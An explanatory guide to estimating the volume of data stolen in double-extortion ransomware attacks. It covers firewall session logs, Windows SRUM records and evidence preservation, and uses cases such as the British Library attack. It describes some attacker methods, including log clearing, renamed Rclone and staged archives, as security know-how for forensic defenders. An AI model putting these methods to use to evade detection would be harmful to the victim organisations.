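# Estimating how much data was stolen in double-extortion ransomware attacks

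## What has to be measured after a double-extortion attack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts the files on a victim's computers, after which the attackers offer to sell the key needed to open them. In a double-extortion attack, the group copies files out of the network before encrypting them, and also threatens to publish the copies. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the term this way, and adds that some groups skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone. The share of all cyber incidents involving data extortion rose from 2% in 2020 to over 15% in 2025, according to SC Media's *Data extortion attacks on the rise*.

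The copying step is called exfiltration. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) uses the US standards agency NIST's definition, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) examined the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, handled in 2025. It found confirmed or suspected data theft in about 77% of them, up from 57% the year before. As the suspected cases show, even professionals with access to the victim's machines cannot always determine whether data was taken, let alone how much.

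Good backups let a victim restore encrypted files, but they don't help with the copies the attackers took. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim can't identify stolen data by looking for missing files. Investigators have to infer what was taken from the traces left behind, which vary with how the attackers carried out the attack.

### From entry to leak site

The period in which data could have been stolen begins when the attackers get in. In about a third of Mandiant's 2025 cases they exploited, or probably exploited, a software flaw, most often in a firewall or a VPN (the gateway through which staff log in from outside). Others used stolen passwords. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) is an unusually full account by a victim, covering the Rhysida group's attack of October 2023. The Library's advisers found the first sign of an intruder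 at 23:29 on 25 October, at least three days before anyone recognised the attack, on a server that outside contractors and IT staff used for remote access. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, attributed the escalation of the attack to an administrator account that lacked multi-factor authentication, a second login check on top of the password, in its *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025).

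Once inside, the intruders collect more passwords, move from machine to machine and look for files worth stealing. They find some of these files with crude keyword searches. In one case that Sadayappan and colleagues describe, the attackers searched for "passport", "i9" (a US form that proves the right to work) and "cyber insurance", the last perhaps to learn how much the victim could pay. At the British Library, the attackers found around 40% of the documents they copied by searching file and folder names for words such as "passport" and "confidential". They got the rest by copying whole sections of the drives that belonged to the finance, technology and personnel teams. They also used the Library's own administration tools to back up 22 databases, and stole the copies.

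The attackers then stage the data, gathering the chosen files in one place before sending them out. They usually compress the files into archives with ordinary tools like WinRAR and 7-Zip. Kroll's *Data Exfiltration in Ransomware Attacks* (2021) explains that this makes the files much smaller and the upload quicker. Some attackers skip staging. In one case IBM worked on, they sent data directly from nearly two dozen machines to several cloud storage accounts.

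The upload tends to use ordinary software as well. Rclone, a legitimate command-line program for copying files to remote storage, appeared in about 28% of the intrusions where Mandiant confirmed or suspected theft. The FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2026), an advisory on the Gunra group, describes attackers who worked mainly between ten at night and six in the morning and sent one victim's archives to the file-sharing service Mega. The FBI puts the volume at up to tens of terabytes. An archive crosses the network in small packets, each containing some of the file data, called the payload, and a header with addresses and other control information. Because of these headers, and because the sender repeats lost packets, a device counting bytes at the edge of the network may record somewhat more than the payload.

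The attackers then try to hide what they did. Gunra's attackers deleted system and network logs and cleared their command history. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory on the Medusa group that the agency updated in August 2026, reports that Medusa's attackers also disguised the Rclone program by renaming it to something like "lsp.exe". Deleting logs seldom removes every record, and some useful records are held outside the victim's network. The best figure for the British Library's outgoing traffic came from its internet provider, Jisc, which saw an unusual 440 GB leave at 1.30 am on 28 October.

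Encryption comes near the end of the attack, and is generally when the victim notices it. A member of the Library's technology team found the network inaccessible at 07:35 that same morning, six hours after the attackers had taken the data. Encryption also further damages the evidence. Kroll points out that firewall logs stored on the network are often encrypted with everything else.

A ransom note then sets a deadline. Medusa gives victims 48 hours to make contact, and Gunra gives them five to seven days. If they refuse, the group names them on its leak site, a website where it lists victims and publishes their data. Medusa's site shows a countdown for each victim, and the group sells extra days at $10,000 each. Gunra's site typically shows a preview that lists directories but not the contents of files. The listing and the claims around it are some evidence of what was stolen, but the group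 has reasons to exaggerate. Leak sites are also an incomplete record of thefts, because groups mostly post victims who refused to negotiate or broke off talks. The British Library did not pay, and Rhysida put its data up for auction and then released it on the dark web.

### Four quantities

People ask after such an attack how big the theft was, and four different quantities can serve as the answer.

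Firewalls and internet providers count the bytes sent over a network. Their records show where the traffic went and how much there was, but little about what it contained. Kroll gives the example of an examiner who may be unable to tell a holiday photograph from a very sensitive secret file.

The size of the original files is the space they took up on the victim's disks before compression. Downloading and unpacking the published archives gives roughly the same figure. A leak-site post may quote either this figure or the size of the archives, and readers often cannot tell which.

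The number and kind of files have to be measured separately from their total size, because half a million scanned letters can take up as much space as one large database. The number of people or records affected depends on what the files contain. A record here is a single entry, such as one customer's order, so one person may have dozens.

The estimated size of a theft can vary widely depending on what is measured. In an invented example, attackers copy a company's personnel drive, which holds 200,000 files totalling 300 GB, including two copies of the same 100 GB folder. They compress everything into 150 GB of archives and upload them. The firewall records 155 GB because it also counts packet headers and repeated packets. A reviewer later finds that nearly all the personal data is in one 20 MB spreadsheet, which lists the names and addresses of 40,000 current and former employees.

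| Who gives the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall analyst | 155 GB | Bytes sent over the network |
| Ransomware group | 300 GB, 200,000 files | Original files, duplicates included |
| Company's reviewers | 200 GB, 130,000 files | Original files, duplicates removed |
| Company's lawyers | 40,000 people | Individuals named in the files |

All of these figures are correct, but a newspaper reader who saw the first two would probably conclude that the company was hiding half the theft or that the gang had doubled it. No standard rate converts one figure into another. Text and spreadsheets shrink a great deal under compression while photographs and video hardly shrink at all, so the ratio depends on which kinds of files were stolen, and investigators don't yet know that.

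Duplicates like those in the example also occur in practice. The British Library found that its older applications relied on staff to transfer data between systems by hand, which increased the amount of customer and staff data held in multiple copies on its network. Its published figures also have the kind of gap that the example produces. Jisc observed 440 GB leaving the network, while the Library says the attackers copied some 600 GB of files, just under half a million documents. The Library equates the two figures without explaining the difference. Either compression by about a quarter or a further upload that nobody noticed would explain it, but the two published totals aren't enough to tell which.

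Of the four measures, the number of people affected is the most loosely tied to the volume of data stolen. After the attack on the Japanese brewer Asahi in September 2025, the Qilin group claimed to have stolen 27 GB, less than a twentieth of the British Library's total. Yet teiss' *Asahi Discloses September Data Incident Affecting Almost 2 Million People* reports that the company said the incident had compromised the personal data of almost 2 million people. ITPro's *Impact of Asahi cyber attack laid bare* includes 1.5 million customers among those exposed. The gang's figure may be wrong, but it is consistent with 2 million people, since it works out at about 13 kilobytes each, enough for a name, an address and a telephone number.

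The same problem would arise if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let whoever holds them run it. Investigators might know how many bytes left the network but not whether those bytes were a whole model, a compressed one, part of one, or several copies.

### Gigabytes and gibibytes

Some figures appear to disagree only because they use different units. A gigabyte (GB) is 1,000,000,000 bytes. A gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, or 1,073,741,824 (NIST, *gibibyte*), about 7% more. The gap widens with larger units because each step up multiplies by 1,024 in the binary system and by 1,000 in the decimal system. A tebibyte (TiB) is 1,099,511,627,776 bytes (TechTarget, *tebibyte (TiB)*), about 10% more than a terabyte (TB).

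Confusion between decimal and binary units arises when figures are mislabelled. Windows, for example, measures file sizes in binary units but labels them "GB". If an investigator copies 20 "TB" from a Windows screen, a provider's decimal count of the same data will be about 2 TB higher. Mistaking bits for bytes causes a larger error, and network engineers usually quote speeds in bits. CentOS's *Data Size Terminology Reference Table* gives a gigabit as 125 million bytes, an eighth of a gigabyte, so confusing the two throws an estimate out by a factor of eight.

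The unit check is worth doing first because it is quick and can rule out explanations. If Jisc's figure of 440 GB was in gibibytes, it would equal about 472 GB. That is still far short of the Library's 600 GB, so something other than units explains most of the gap.

### Who needs which number

Different parties need to know different things about the stolen data. Regulators and affected individuals care mainly about whose data it was and what kind. CISA advises American organisations to tell affected individuals what type of information was exposed, and to warn other businesses if the stolen data included personal information stored on their behalf. A breach of electronic health records may mean notifying federal agencies and in some cases the media. A figure in gigabytes is not enough to meet any of these duties. It is probably not enough for insurers either when a policy covers notification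 letters and credit monitoring, since those costs rise with the number of people affected.

A negotiator mainly needs to know whether the group holds what it claims and how much harm publication would do. The volume stolen affects the ransom less than one might expect. According to CISA, Medusa's attackers research a victim's finances and base their demands on its published revenue. But the kind of files stolen can determine whether paying is worth considering at all, and comparing the size of the original files with the number of bytes sent gives a rough check on the group's claim.

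Investigators can usually establish the volume of stolen data first, but it is the quantity the fewest people ask for. IBM's responders write that an investigation often establishes how the attackers got in, how they moved around and even how much they took, while the nature of the data stays unclear. Victims may be pressed to respond before they know what was taken. Medusa wants contact within 48 hours and offers a lower price for quick payment. On 21 November, more than three weeks after the attack on the British Library, its board discussed its advisers' findings, and the Library expected the detailed analysis of the copied files to last until the end of March. It could not examine the 22 databases properly until it had rebuilt some of the systems needed to read them.

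So organisations make decisions using an early number or none at all. Even a count of outgoing bytes is useful at that stage, because it can show that a large theft probably happened and that some claims about its size are implausible. In IBM's experience, an organisation that can't put an upper limit on the theft may have to assume that the attackers took everything they could reach, which is often expensive. The law in some places presumes something similar. The British Library assumed that its staff's personal data had probably been stolen and immediately bought credit monitoring for all of them, months before the review of the files was due to finish.

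## Saving the records that survive log wiping

An organisation can put an upper limit on how much data was stolen only if it has records for the machines and hours involved, and many of those records disappear within days. Attackers wipe some, and more are missing because the victim never collected them or kept them too briefly.

### How often logs are missing

The clearest figures on missing logs come from *It takes two* (2025), a report by the British security company Sophos. It covers 413 attacks of all kinds that Sophos handled in 2024, and logs were missing in 47% of them. The share was 66% among organisations that called Sophos in after an attack, and 39% among customers whose networks it was already monitoring. Ransomware accounted for 65% of the call-outs but 29% of the monitored cases, so the share of ransomware attacks with missing logs is probably closer to 66%.

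Wiping accounts for only some of the missing logs. In 20% of the cases the logs were unavailable to investigators, in 17% the attackers had cleared them, and in 7% the victim hadn't kept them long enough. An older report, Sophos' *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped Out Logs in 82% of Attacks* (2023), found logs missing in nearly 42% of its cases. Attackers had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those, or about 34% of the total. The sample was 232 cases, according to Dissent (2023), in *Logs missing in 42% cyberattacks; small business most vulnerable*. The 2024 sample added the monitored customers, whose attackers Sophos often interrupts early, so the drop from 34% to 17% doesn't show that attackers have become less careful.

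Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Missing logs ranked second in its list of other findings, between absent multi-factor authentication (59% of cases) and unprotected machines (29%), so the share of cases with missing logs lies between those figures. Log losses from short retention had doubled in a year, mostly because of firewalls that keep logs for seven days by default, and in some cases only 24 hours.

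Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026) similarly found insufficient logging in 42% of the quarter's cases, up from 18% the quarter before. It gives no sample size, so the jump may be partly chance, and only about a fifth of the cases involved ransomware. Sadayappan and colleagues, who looked only at ransomware, write that attackers often cleared event logs and deleted records of commands and firewall traffic, but they don't give a percentage.

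These gaps affect whether investigators find a theft at all. In the 2026 edition, Sophos confirmed data theft in 50% of ransomware cases and thought it possible in another 4%. A lack of firewall logs contributed to most of the uncertainty. The combined 54% is well below Mandiant's 77%. Sophos mostly serves small organisations, which may have fewer logs that would show a theft, though attackers may also steal from them less often.

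Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) notes that in many cases its responders found the evidence in the logs when they looked back. That refers to signs of the attack in general, and a log that reveals an intruder may still be useless for measuring how much data the intruder uploaded.

### Why a log is missing

Investigators need to know why a log is missing, because the reason determines where else they should look.

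Windows doesn't log access to individual files by default, because copying tens of thousands of files could generate tens of thousands of entries. If nobody enabled this logging, there are no entries for forensic techniques to recover. IBM's responders rarely find it enabled at organisations that haven't already suffered a large theft.

Other logs existed but filled up. Once a Windows event log reaches its maximum size, new entries replace the oldest. Cisco Talos found domain controllers, the servers that check staff logins, that held only a few hours of security logs. Fragments of the older entries may still be on the disk, and another machine may have received copies of them.

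If ransomware has encrypted a log, victims should keep the file, because a key may later come from the attackers, the police or a researcher who finds a flaw in the encryption.

Wiping a log usually leaves a record, because Windows writes event 1102 when someone clears the security log and event 104 when someone clears the system log. If the security log starts with event 1102 at 01:40 on the night of the attack, somebody wiped it at 01:40. A full log with no such event has most likely just dropped its oldest entries.

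### What clearing the event logs leaves in place

Attackers often clear logs with wevtutil, a utility that comes with Windows. It empties the event logs, which one Windows service maintains, but doesn't touch the records that other parts of Windows keep in separate files.

One source of these records is the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM), which Windows uses to track how much data and power each program consumes. It stores the results in a separate database, where investigators can look up how many bytes a program like Rclone sent.

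The file system also keeps records, which it needs to find files on the disk. On a standard Windows disk, a master file table holds the name, size and dates of every file, and a deleted file's entry stays until Windows reuses the space. A separate change journal records when programs create, rename and delete files. Attackers who stage archives and then delete them may therefore leave behind the archives' names and sometimes their sizes.

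A running machine's memory can contain recent commands, open network connections and pieces of the cleared logs. This evidence matters most when attackers use tools that run in memory and write very little to disk, a problem Kroll raised in 2021. Such tools have since become less common. Mandiant found the best known, Cobalt Strike's Beacon, in roughly 60% of ransomware cases in 2021 and 2% in 2025, though some tool of this general type still appeared in about 15% of cases in 2025.

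The attackers' own software also leaves files behind. Rclone normally saves a configuration file with the details of the storage account it uploads to, and this file stays on the disk until somebody deletes it.

Clearing the logs on one machine also doesn't affect records on other devices, such as the firewall, a central log server or the internet provider's equipment. Investigators should save records from devices that don't run Windows too. In one case that Sadayappan and colleagues describe, the attackers downloaded Rclone onto a network storage server and uploaded the data directly from there. A search of the staff's computers would probably have found no trace of that upload.

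An attacker with administrator rights can destroy most of the records on a machine, including the SRUM database and the change journal. Those two tend to survive because attackers are in a hurry or don't know about them, so investigators can't count on finding them.

### What to collect first

Forensic examiners collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. The lifetimes below are rough because they depend on settings and how busy the machine is.

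| Order | Source | Typical lifetime | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory | Until the machine restarts or loses power | Normal use, which overwrites parts of it within minutes |
| 2 | Logs stored on the firewall | One day to a few weeks | Heavy traffic, little storage |
| 3 | File-system change journal | Hours on a busy server, days or weeks on a quiet PC | Encryption, large copying jobs |
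| 4 | Deleted files, captured in a disk image | Weeks or months on a hard disk, sometimes minutes on a solid-state drive | Continued use, restoring from backup |
| 5 | SRUM | About 30 to 60 days | Reinstalling Windows |
| 5 | Tool configuration files | Until someone deletes them | Clean-up by attackers or IT staff |
| 5 | Central, cloud and internet provider logs | Often 30 to 90 days | The holder's retention settings |

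The firewall log is the most urgent thing to save after memory. In the 2026 edition, Sophos put the typical theft 1.87 hours before someone detected the attack. A firewall that keeps 24 hours of logs would overwrite the record of that upload about 22 hours after detection, while one that keeps seven days of logs would give the victim most of a week to save it. The firewall at Medlab, an Australian pathology company, kept one hour of logs.

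Even seven days of logs may not reach back to the break-in. *A case for expeditious investigations* (Moore, 2025) puts attackers' average time inside the network at between 7 and 17 days, based on the ransomware cases that the Australian security firm CyberCX handled in 2024. Records of any data they sent out in the first week could be gone from the log by the time the victim finds the encryption.

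The change journal has a different weakness. The ransomware fills it with new entries, which overwrite the older ones. The journal's default size is often 32 MB, and an entry takes up about 100 bytes. If encrypting and renaming one file generates five entries, the whole journal is overwritten after about 65,000 files. Encrypting a server with half a million documents, roughly the number that the British Library's attackers copied, would overwrite the journal seven or eight times. The journal is more likely to be useful on machines that the ransomware missed or where the victim interrupted the encryption.

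A disk image is a complete copy of a disk, including the space that deleted files used to occupy. At 150 MB per second, imaging a 2 TB disk takes about 3.7 hours, and imaging two dozen of them one after another takes nearly four days. Investigators therefore often start by copying only the most useful files from every machine, such as the event logs, the SRUM database, the master file table and the journal, which usually takes minutes per machine. They can then make full images of the few machines that matter most.

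SRUM records last long enough that collecting them can wait a little, except for the most recent figures. Windows writes new figures to the database about once an hour, so cutting the power can lose the latest ones. Those could include the end of an upload that finished shortly before the victim noticed the attack.

Records held by other companies tend to last longer, but they still need to be requested on the first day because the victim doesn't control when those companies delete them. Cisco Talos handled cases in which cloud records didn't go back as far as the break-in. Talos and IBM both recommend keeping central logs for at least 90 days, which helps only organisations that did so before the attack.

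### Evidence against quick recovery

Staff destroy a good deal of evidence while trying to get the organisation running again. Switching a machine off wipes its memory, though that can still be the right decision if the ransomware is encrypting files and there is no other way to stop it. CISA's ransomware guide recommends disconnecting machines from the network, and powering down only those that staff can't disconnect. A disconnected machine can't upload anything more, and its memory stays available. Staff can often pause a virtual machine and save its memory to a file.

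Restoring from backup too early does more lasting damage because it overwrites the disk that held the SRUM database, configuration files and deleted archives. Kroll advises victims not to restore any machine until they have spoken to a forensic examiner.

Restoring early can also fail to end the attack. Moore describes a small business whose IT provider found the encryption in the morning and restored everything before anyone else noticed. The attackers had left AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-access program, on several workstations. They encrypted the network again the next night, and a couple more times before the provider called for help. By then they had also stolen data. Another company rebuilt its network without checking its Microsoft cloud accounts, where the attackers had created an administrator account. The attackers later used that account to download everything in the company's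 SharePoint file store and delete the originals.

Moore works for a firm that sells investigations, and chose cases in which skipping one went badly. Waiting also does harm, particularly at a hospital that can't treat patients normally while its systems are down. But doing nothing for a week is bad for both recovery and evidence. IBM warns that Windows continually reuses the page file and the hibernation file, which hold parts of memory on the disk, so waiting a week to image the disk, or restarting the machine even once, can destroy crucial evidence.

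Victims can often avoid choosing between preserving evidence and restoring quickly by removing the original disks and restoring onto new ones. New disks are cheap for an ordinary PC or server, but replacing those in a large storage system is much harder. Where replacement isn't possible, a sensible compromise is to spend the first few hours exporting the firewall logs, capturing memory from a few machines and copying the key files from all of them. Recovery can then begin everywhere except on the machines that the attackers probably used for staging or uploading. This preserves most of the available evidence and takes less than a day.

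### Recording what the evidence covers

Investigators should write down what each source covers as they collect it. If a firewall log covers Monday and shows no large upload, that is evidence that none crossed that firewall that day. A log that starts on Tuesday provides no evidence about Monday, but people easily confuse the two cases once someone has summarised both as "no sign of exfiltration".

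The entries in the table below come from an invented attack, and an investigator would replace them with their own. The attackers got in at 02:00 on Monday and encrypted the network 96 hours later, at 02:00 on Friday. They could reach 30 workstations and 10 servers. The company has two internet lines, and its main firewall keeps 72 hours of logs, which an investigator exported at 14:00 on Friday.

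| Source | Machines or routes covered | Hours covered | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 servers | Friday 11:00, with traces of earlier activity | Staff had restarted or switched off the other 37 machines |
| Main firewall | Main internet line | Tuesday 14:00 to Friday 02:00 (60 of 96) | First 36 hours overwritten |
| Backup firewall | None | None | Nobody had enabled logging |
| Change journals | 30 workstations | At least Wednesday 20:00 to Friday 02:00 (30 of 96) | Encryption filled the journals on the servers |
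| SRUM | 30 workstations, 6 servers | All 96, except possibly the last hour | Staff had restored 4 servers from backup |
| Event logs | 28 machines | All 96 | Attackers cleared 8 machines, staff restored 4 |
| Internet provider | Both lines | Not yet known | Requested Friday 15:00 |

The most serious gap is the first 36 hours on the four restored servers. Neither the firewall nor the servers have any record of that period, so the company can't rule out a large upload from those servers unless the provider's records go back to Monday. If someone had exported the firewall log at 08:00 on Friday, the gap would have been six hours shorter.

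## Counting outbound bytes with firewall records and SRUM

The saved records usually contain two counts of outgoing data. The firewall's log shows where the data went but often not which program sent it, while SRUM, on each Windows machine, shows the program but not the destination. Neither is very reliable alone, but investigators can find many of the errors in one by comparing it with the other.

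### What a session record contains

A session is one connection between two machines, from opening to closing. For each session, a firewall log typically gives the start and end times, the addresses of both machines, the rule that let the traffic through, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. Routers can produce similar entries called flow records, often in the NetFlow format. Kroll considers firewall logs the best evidence of data leaving a network.

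The "bytes sent" column usually counts data sent by the machine that opened the connection. If Rclone on a company server uploads files to a cloud account, the server opened the connection, so the stolen data appears under bytes sent. But if the attackers log in through the VPN and pull the files out to their own computer, their computer opened the connection, so the same data appears under bytes received, and an investigator who adds up only bytes sent will miss it.

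Investigators can choose which destinations to count by ranking outside addresses by how much data they received during the attack, then looking up who owns the top ones. An upload tends to stand out because the machine sends far more than it receives, often at night and to an address the company has never contacted. NCC Group's *detecting rclone an effective tool for exfiltration* reports that attackers frequently leave Rclone running for several hours. They often send the data to Mega, but NCC Group also saw them moving to rented servers, for which an ownership lookup shows only the hosting company.

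Traffic to well-known cloud services is harder to judge. If staff use the same service as the attackers, the log may show both groups' traffic under the same addresses, so an investigator who excludes a familiar provider may also exclude the stolen data.

### Adding up the bytes

The log below is invented. It shows one finance department PC on the night of an attack.

| Session | Period the entry covers | Destination | Bytes sent |
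|---|---|---|---|
| A | 01:10 to 02:10, still open | Unfamiliar hosting company | 38 GB |
| A | 01:10 to 03:10, still open | Unfamiliar hosting company | 76 GB |
| A | 01:10 to 03:52, closed | Unfamiliar hosting company | 101 GB |
| B | 03:55 to 04:40, closed | Unfamiliar hosting company | 27 GB |
| C | 01:00 to 01:45, closed | Company's backup provider | 12 GB |

The PC uploaded 128 GB to the hosting company, about half of the last column's 254 GB total. The three entries for session A are running totals, so only the last one counts. Session C is the nightly backup, which was about the same size as usual. That leaves 101 GB plus 27 GB.

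In this case the normal traffic went to a separate destination, so the investigator could leave it out. When staff and attackers use the same service, the investigator has to estimate the normal amount and subtract it. Suppose a company sends between 8 and 14 GB to a cloud service on ordinary Saturday nights, and sent 95 GB on the Saturday night of the attack. The excess is between 81 and 87 GB. This estimate requires records from several ordinary Saturdays, which a firewall that keeps only a week of logs won't have.

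Subtracting normal traffic also works only if that traffic took place. Attackers often disable backups before encrypting a network. If the 12 GB backup didn't run that night, subtracting it removes 12 GB of stolen data from the estimate. Investigators can usually find out whether it ran from the backup program's log or the backup provider.

### Where firewall totals go wrong

Adding up running totals can greatly overstate how much data was sent. If a session sends data at a steady rate and the firewall logs a running total *n* times, the sum of the entries is (*n* + 1)/2 times the true figure. Three entries give double the true figure. A firewall that writes an entry every two minutes would produce 90 entries in three hours, and their sum would be 45.5 times the true figure. Grouping the entries by session and keeping only the largest figure from each group corrects this. Firewalls eventually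 reuse session numbers, so the grouping should also include the start time and the addresses.

Router flow records generally count only the bytes since the previous entry, so the investigator needs to add all the entries together. Checking one long session will usually show whether a log uses these separate counts or running totals, because running totals never fall.

Some routers record only a sample of the traffic, such as one packet in every 1,000, and the investigator multiplies the result by 1,000. This works well for large uploads. Sending 100 GB takes about 68 million full-sized packets, so the sample would contain about 68,000 of them, with a typical random error of 1/√68,000, or about 0.4%. The method is unreliable for small transfers, because sending 1 MB takes only about 685 packets and there is a roughly even chance that the sample contains none of them. The more likely mistake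 is forgetting to multiply, which makes a 100 GB theft look like 100 MB.

Many firewalls log a session only when it closes, so an upload that was still running when someone exported the log or when the firewall restarted will be missing from the export. Firewalls keep a separate table of open sessions, which investigators should save along with the log.

Packet headers have a smaller and more predictable effect. A standard packet is at most 1,500 bytes, including at least 40 bytes of headers. A firewall that counts whole packets will therefore record at least 2.7% more than the payload, or 3.6% more if the packets include a common 12-byte optional field. Repeated packets and encryption add a little more. In the invented log, 128 GB of traffic contained about 124 GB of archives.

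Downloads also create outgoing bytes, because the receiving machine confirms the packets it receives. With one 40-byte confirmation for every two packets, downloading 100 GB creates about 1.4 GB of outgoing data. A gigabyte or two sent to a site that supplies large downloads is therefore weak evidence of theft.

The most dangerous errors leave an upload out of the log entirely. Many firewalls set logging separately for each rule, and administrators who care mainly about intruders getting in may log only blocked or incoming connections. The resulting log can look complete while containing no outbound sessions. Investigators can check for this by looking for the web browsing that staff must have done on a working day. If that is missing too, the firewall wasn't logging outbound traffic.

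Data can also leave without passing through the firewall, for example over a second internet line, a branch office's own connection or a mobile phone. Baggett (2017), in *System Resource Utilization Monitor*, imagines attackers who connect a company machine to a neighbour's open Wi-Fi and send a stolen database over it. The company's firewall would have no record of the upload, but SRUM on the machine would show the program, the number of bytes and the name of the Wi-Fi network.

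### How SRUM counts

Microsoft introduced SRUM in Windows 8 and turns it on by default. According to *Evidence of Execution* (2026), a guide for forensic examiners, SRUM is part of the Windows Diagnostic Policy Service and stores its data in C:\Windows\System32\sru\SRUDB.dat. Task Manager shows a small part of this data, but its button for deleting usage history doesn't immediately remove the entries from the database.

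Windows writes a SRUM entry about once an hour for each program that used the network, recording the bytes the program sent and received since the previous entry. The timestamp shows when Windows wrote the entry. If one entry is timestamped 02:43 and the next 03:43, the program sent the second entry's bytes at some point in that hour, but SRUM doesn't record exactly when.

A normal shutdown may not save the latest figures. Older versions of Windows wrote them to the database at that point, but *Evidence of Execution* reports that versions from Windows 10 version 2004 (released in 2020) onward do not do so reliably. In tests with two shutdowns less than ten minutes apart, the figures reached the database only after the machine had been started again and had run until more than an hour had passed since the previous entry. A normal shutdown did produce entries in a Windows 11 test by the blogger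 ogmini (2025), in *David Cowen Sunday Funday Challenge*, so the fault seems to depend on timing.

An abrupt loss of power is worse because an hour of records may be missing, and a program sending at 200 megabits per second can transfer 90 GB in that time. The power loss may also leave the database inconsistent, in which case it needs repair before most tools can read it.

SRUM usually keeps data for 30 to 60 days, though administrators can change that period, according to Afonin's *Analyzing the Windows SRUM Database* (2025). When someone turns on a machine that has been switched off, Windows will usually delete entries more than 30 days old right away, so investigators who reach a machine late should copy the disk without starting Windows. Older copies of the database may exist in Volume Shadow Copies, the snapshots that Windows makes of its disks, although ransomware usually deletes those.

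### Extracting bytes by program and user

1. Copy the whole sru folder, because files next to the database may contain entries that Windows hasn't yet merged into it. Copy the SOFTWARE registry file from C:\Windows\System32\config as well. Windows locks the database while it is running, so a live machine requires a tool that can copy locked files.
2. Run the command "esentutl /mh SRUDB.dat" on the copy to see whether Windows closed the database properly. If it didn't, the same utility can repair it. *Evidence of Execution* advises doing this on a machine with the same version and build of Windows. Repair can discard damaged entries, so keep an untouched copy.
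3. Open the database with SRUM-DUMP, a free program by Baggett that converts it into an Excel workbook. SrumECmd, which Packt's *SRUM* recommends, does a similar job.
4. In the sheet for network data usage, select the entries for the hours in question. Remove any with the interface type "loopback", which is traffic that a machine sends to itself.
5. Group the remaining entries by program and user account, and add up the bytes sent. These are separate hourly amounts and not running totals, so adding them is correct.

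SRUM identifies the account by its security identifier, a code that Windows gives to each user. The database keeps this code after someone deletes the account, and it keeps a program's path after the attackers delete the program.

Sorting the results by bytes sent is a more reliable way to find an upload than searching for "rclone.exe". Elastic's *Potential Data Exfiltration via Rclone* warns that attackers rename the program to look like a security or backup tool, and Medusa's attackers renamed it "lsp.exe". SRUM would list the upload under the false name, but renaming the program doesn't change how much it uploads. A "backup" program that sent 120 GB from a user's Downloads folder deserves attention.

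When a computer uses a VPN, Windows may count the same data twice, once for the program that sends it and again for the VPN software that passes it over the physical connection. SRUM records the interface type for each entry, so investigators can add up the physical connections separately and see whether the result is half the overall total.

### Which machines have SRUM

There is good evidence that SRUM is available on ordinary PCs. *Evidence of Execution* describes it in Windows 8 and every later client version, including the Enterprise editions that companies use. The evidence is limited for servers, which often hold the most valuable files.

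Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a list of the server versions that record network use in SRUM. One analyst's notes, *SRUM (System Resource Usage Monitor)*, report finding no SRUDB.dat on Windows Server 2016. Baggett's scenario involves SRUM data from a compromised server, but the case is invented, and the machine joins the neighbours' Wi-Fi, which sounds more like a laptop. Afonin (2026), in *Investigating Windows File System Artifacts Under C:\Windows*, warns that records of this kind can differ between client and server editions and between builds.

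So investigators should check that each server has the SRUM file and that it contains network entries for the right dates. The invented attack in the previous section, where six servers had usable SRUM data, may be a favourable case. Missing SRUM data matters because NCC Group found that internal file servers with unrestricted internet access were common targets. If attackers run Rclone directly on a server without SRUM, the firewall may be the only counter that recorded the upload.

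Windows Server's User Access Logging can keep up to three years of records of who connected to the server. The records contain names, addresses and times but don't measure uploads. They could still show that one PC connected to the file server at 01:00 on the night of the attack, and investigators would then check that PC's SRUM data first.

Machines that don't run Windows have no SRUM, including most network storage devices and many of the hosts that run companies' virtual machines. Mandiant saw attackers upload data directly from one such storage device. Windows does record SRUM data inside a virtual machine, as ogmini's test showed. But restoring a virtual machine to an earlier snapshot replaces its SRUM database with the older one, so staff should save the current disk first.

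### How accurate SRUM is

Nobody seems to have published a large controlled test of SRUM's network counts. Two bloggers have published small ones.

In the more careful of the two, ogmini set up a Windows 11 Pro virtual machine, deleted the SRUM database to start afresh, and uploaded a file of 989,855,744 bytes to a file-sharing website with Microsoft Edge. SRUM recorded 1,003,993,221 bytes sent by Edge, 1.4% more than the size of the file. Some of the extra was probably other browser traffic, because SRUM combines everything a program sends into one total.

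That 1.4% is lower than expected. *Evidence of Execution* states that SRUM's figures include packet overhead, but standard headers alone would have added at least 2.7%. Windows may have counted the data before dividing it into standard-sized packets, in which case SRUM would normally give a slightly lower figure than a firewall for the same upload. A single upload isn't enough to establish that.

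*An Overview of SRUM Forensics* (2022) describes the other test, which used Meterpreter, a tool for controlling a hacked computer, to take a 655 KB document from a Windows 10 machine. SRUM recorded 716,000 bytes sent, which is 7% more than the document's size if a KB is 1,024 bytes, or 9% more if it is 1,000. Meterpreter also sends data back whenever its operator types a command, and this extra traffic would be a much smaller percentage of a large archive.

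Neither blogger tested Rclone, a server or an upload of hundreds of gigabytes, so these tests don't justify using 1.4% as a standard correction. But an error of that size hardly matters in practice. On the 128 GB upload in the invented log, it is less than 2 GB, while more than 30 GB could go uncounted if the final hour were missing.

SRUM also counts the bytes that each program reads from and writes to disk, which might reveal the size of archives that attackers staged and then deleted. When ogmini copied three files totalling 6.81 GB from one drive to another, SRUM overstated the bytes read by 0.2% and understated the bytes written by 0.8%. These counts warrant more caution than the network counts. *Evidence of Execution* considers the research on them insufficient, and according to a note in the code of Plaso, an open-source forensic program, the meaning of some values in this part of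 the database is undocumented.

### Traffic that never left the building

SRUM probably doesn't record destinations, which is its biggest weakness for measuring theft. Afonin's 2025 article says that it stores outgoing IP addresses, but the other guides don't list a field for them. Afonin's 2026 article suggests getting the destination addresses from event 5156 in the Windows security log, which would be unnecessary if SRUM had them. Windows doesn't write that event by default, and attackers often clear the security log.

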